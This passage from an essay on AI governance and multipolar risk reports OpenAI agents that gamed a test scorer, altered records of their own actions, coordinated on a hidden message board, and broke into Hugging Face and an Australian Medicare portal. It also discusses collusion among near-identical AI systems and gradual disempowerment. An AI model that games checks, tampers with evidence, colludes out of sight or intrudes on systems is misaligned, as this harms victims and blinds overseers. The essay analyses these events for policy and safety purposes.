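Defences also have to reach everyone in time. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the gap between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Few hospitals could install a repair that quickly. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin considered stronger measures, including legal liability for those who build and use AI and, in case that was not enough, the ability to cut the world's available computing power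 by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The largest AI powers would have to agree to such a cut, so a policy designed to avoid central control might still need a concert in an emergency.

### Two attacks that no government ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises what OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found afterwards.

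The agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, and about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages there. They found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, then tried to keep the automatic scorer from noticing. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent found login credentials and designed a malicious upload, and within hours hundreds of agents were using it. Others altered the records of their own actions. About 93 percent of the problems they discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 percent, some of which may have been impossible.

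The other case involved an OpenAI agent researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

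| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Began 8 July, worst on 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | By 12 August |
| The victim learned of it | By 16 July, when it disclosed the attack | 11 September, when staff read an email from OpenAI |
| Victim learned that OpenAI was responsible | By 21 July, when OpenAI said so publicly | From the same email |

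On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. In the Australian case, it sent its warning to a public tip-off inbox, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Anthropic's models had also entered three organisations' systems without authorisation.

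### What retaliation could have meant

Suppose the victims in July had been Chinese hospitals. Investigators might have traced the attack to American computers within days. The American government would have sincerely denied any part in it, while OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done. China would have had to accept the denial or punish a state that had not ordered the attack. Austria was in a similar position after the assassination at Sarajevo. Serbian officers had helped to arm the assassins, and Austria held Serbia responsible, although there is little evidence that the Serbian government ordered the killing.

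Threatening the agents would have achieved little, because an agent has no territory and deleting one copy leaves the model intact. The Hugging Face agents did respond to the prospect of a failing score, but by tampering with the evidence. Legal punishment would also be difficult. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have criminal intent. Prosecutors would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody foresaw.

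That leaves the company, which has money to lose and can change how it tests its models. The difficulty is detecting its breaches. Suppose outsiders would discover only one breach in ten, and the fine for a concealed breach is $10 million. Concealing a breach then costs the company $1 million on average, so it will report one only if reporting costs less. If reported breaches drew the same fine, it would do better to stay silent. The Australian government plans to make reporting compulsory and is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that they decided for themselves whether to tell victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

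Australia responded to the breach by regulating companies rather than treating it as an act by the United States. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November it announced a regulator to enforce safety standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country. Australia also controls things the companies want. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that it has refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models on copyrighted work without licences, and that large data centres in which they are partners were awaiting government clearance when the breach became public. But Washington has already condemned Australian rules for online platforms as "censorship", and a smaller state that punishes a foreign company may end up in a dispute with the company's home government.

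All this was manageable because the damage was slight. A government whose power grid had failed would have faced much more pressure to act before it knew who was responsible.

### Losing control without a war

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that peace among AI powers might not be enough to keep people in charge. In one of his stories, companies replace managers and then chief executives with AI because companies that do so outperform the rest. The companies increasingly trade with one another in ways that boards and regulators cannot follow, and eventually use up land, water and air that people need to live. Nobody launches an attack, and stopping one company would change little because others would take its place.

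For example, suppose firms that keep people in charge make up nine tenths of an economy and grow by 10 percent a year, while firms run entirely by AI make up the rest and grow by 20 percent. After 25 years the two groups are about equal in size, and after 50 the AI-run firms account for about 90 percent of the economy, even if no firm changes its policy. Waltz thought competition could produce a balance of power that no ruler intended, and Critch applies similar reasoning to an outcome that nobody would want.

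*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) extends the argument beyond companies, to economies, governments and cultures, which it argues have served people partly because they needed people to take part. A state that raises its revenue from AI companies and relies on machines for its security has less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes can also reinforce one another, for instance if AI companies use their wealth to influence the laws meant to limit them.

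Governments have often stopped competition from pushing every firm towards the worst practice. Laws against child labour, for example, bound all employers at once, so none lost business by obeying. A rule requiring human approval of certain decisions could work the same way within a country. Rival states would find it harder to keep such a rule, because each would fear that the other's armed forces or industries had dropped it.

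Supporters of a distributed AI world add that many AI systems can check one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that having more developers also shortens the lags between them, making it harder for one system to defeat the rest. OpenAI already uses its models to search about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misbehaviour by its agents, though it began only after the damage was done and is checking its own work.

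How well this works depends on how different the systems are. Suppose a plot succeeds only if none of ten systems reports it, and each has a 70 percent chance of staying silent. The plot has about a 3 percent chance of staying secret if the systems decide independently, but a 70 percent chance if they are near-copies that always decide alike. The July agents were copies of two models from one developer, and more than half of those on the message board joined the attack. The alert that led OpenAI to them came from a monitoring tool, not from one of the 500 agents that had stayed out. Systems from rival companies might behave better, but they have not been tested in a comparable way.

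Even AI systems that reliably check one another might agree to sacrifice people, as the great powers sacrificed Poland, so people would need some powerful AI systems on their side.

### How many actors, and of what kind?

Two powers have one relationship to manage, five have ten, and a hundred have 4,950. If each relationship had a 0.1 percent annual chance of a mistaken retaliation, the chance of at least one would be about 1 percent a year with five powers and over 99 percent with a hundred. Most pairs in a large group would have no quarrel, so the real figure would be lower. But a hundred AI companies would still find it harder to reach agreement at a conference than the five ambassadors who settled the Belgian question.

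The precedents therefore apply best to a world where two to perhaps nine governments hold the most powerful AI, nine being the number of states that now have nuclear weapons. They apply to companies only where a government can take responsibility for what its companies do. They offer very little guidance on individuals, against whom states have relied on police work and on keeping dangerous materials scarce, and none on AI systems that act on their own.

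Policy will partly determine which of these worlds emerges. Advanced chips come from a few factories, which could keep the number of leading AI powers small for some time, and governments could accept responsibility for any attack that starts on their territory. In July 2026, though, a company needed a week to find out what its own agents had done, and its government could not have accepted responsibility for their actions any sooner.
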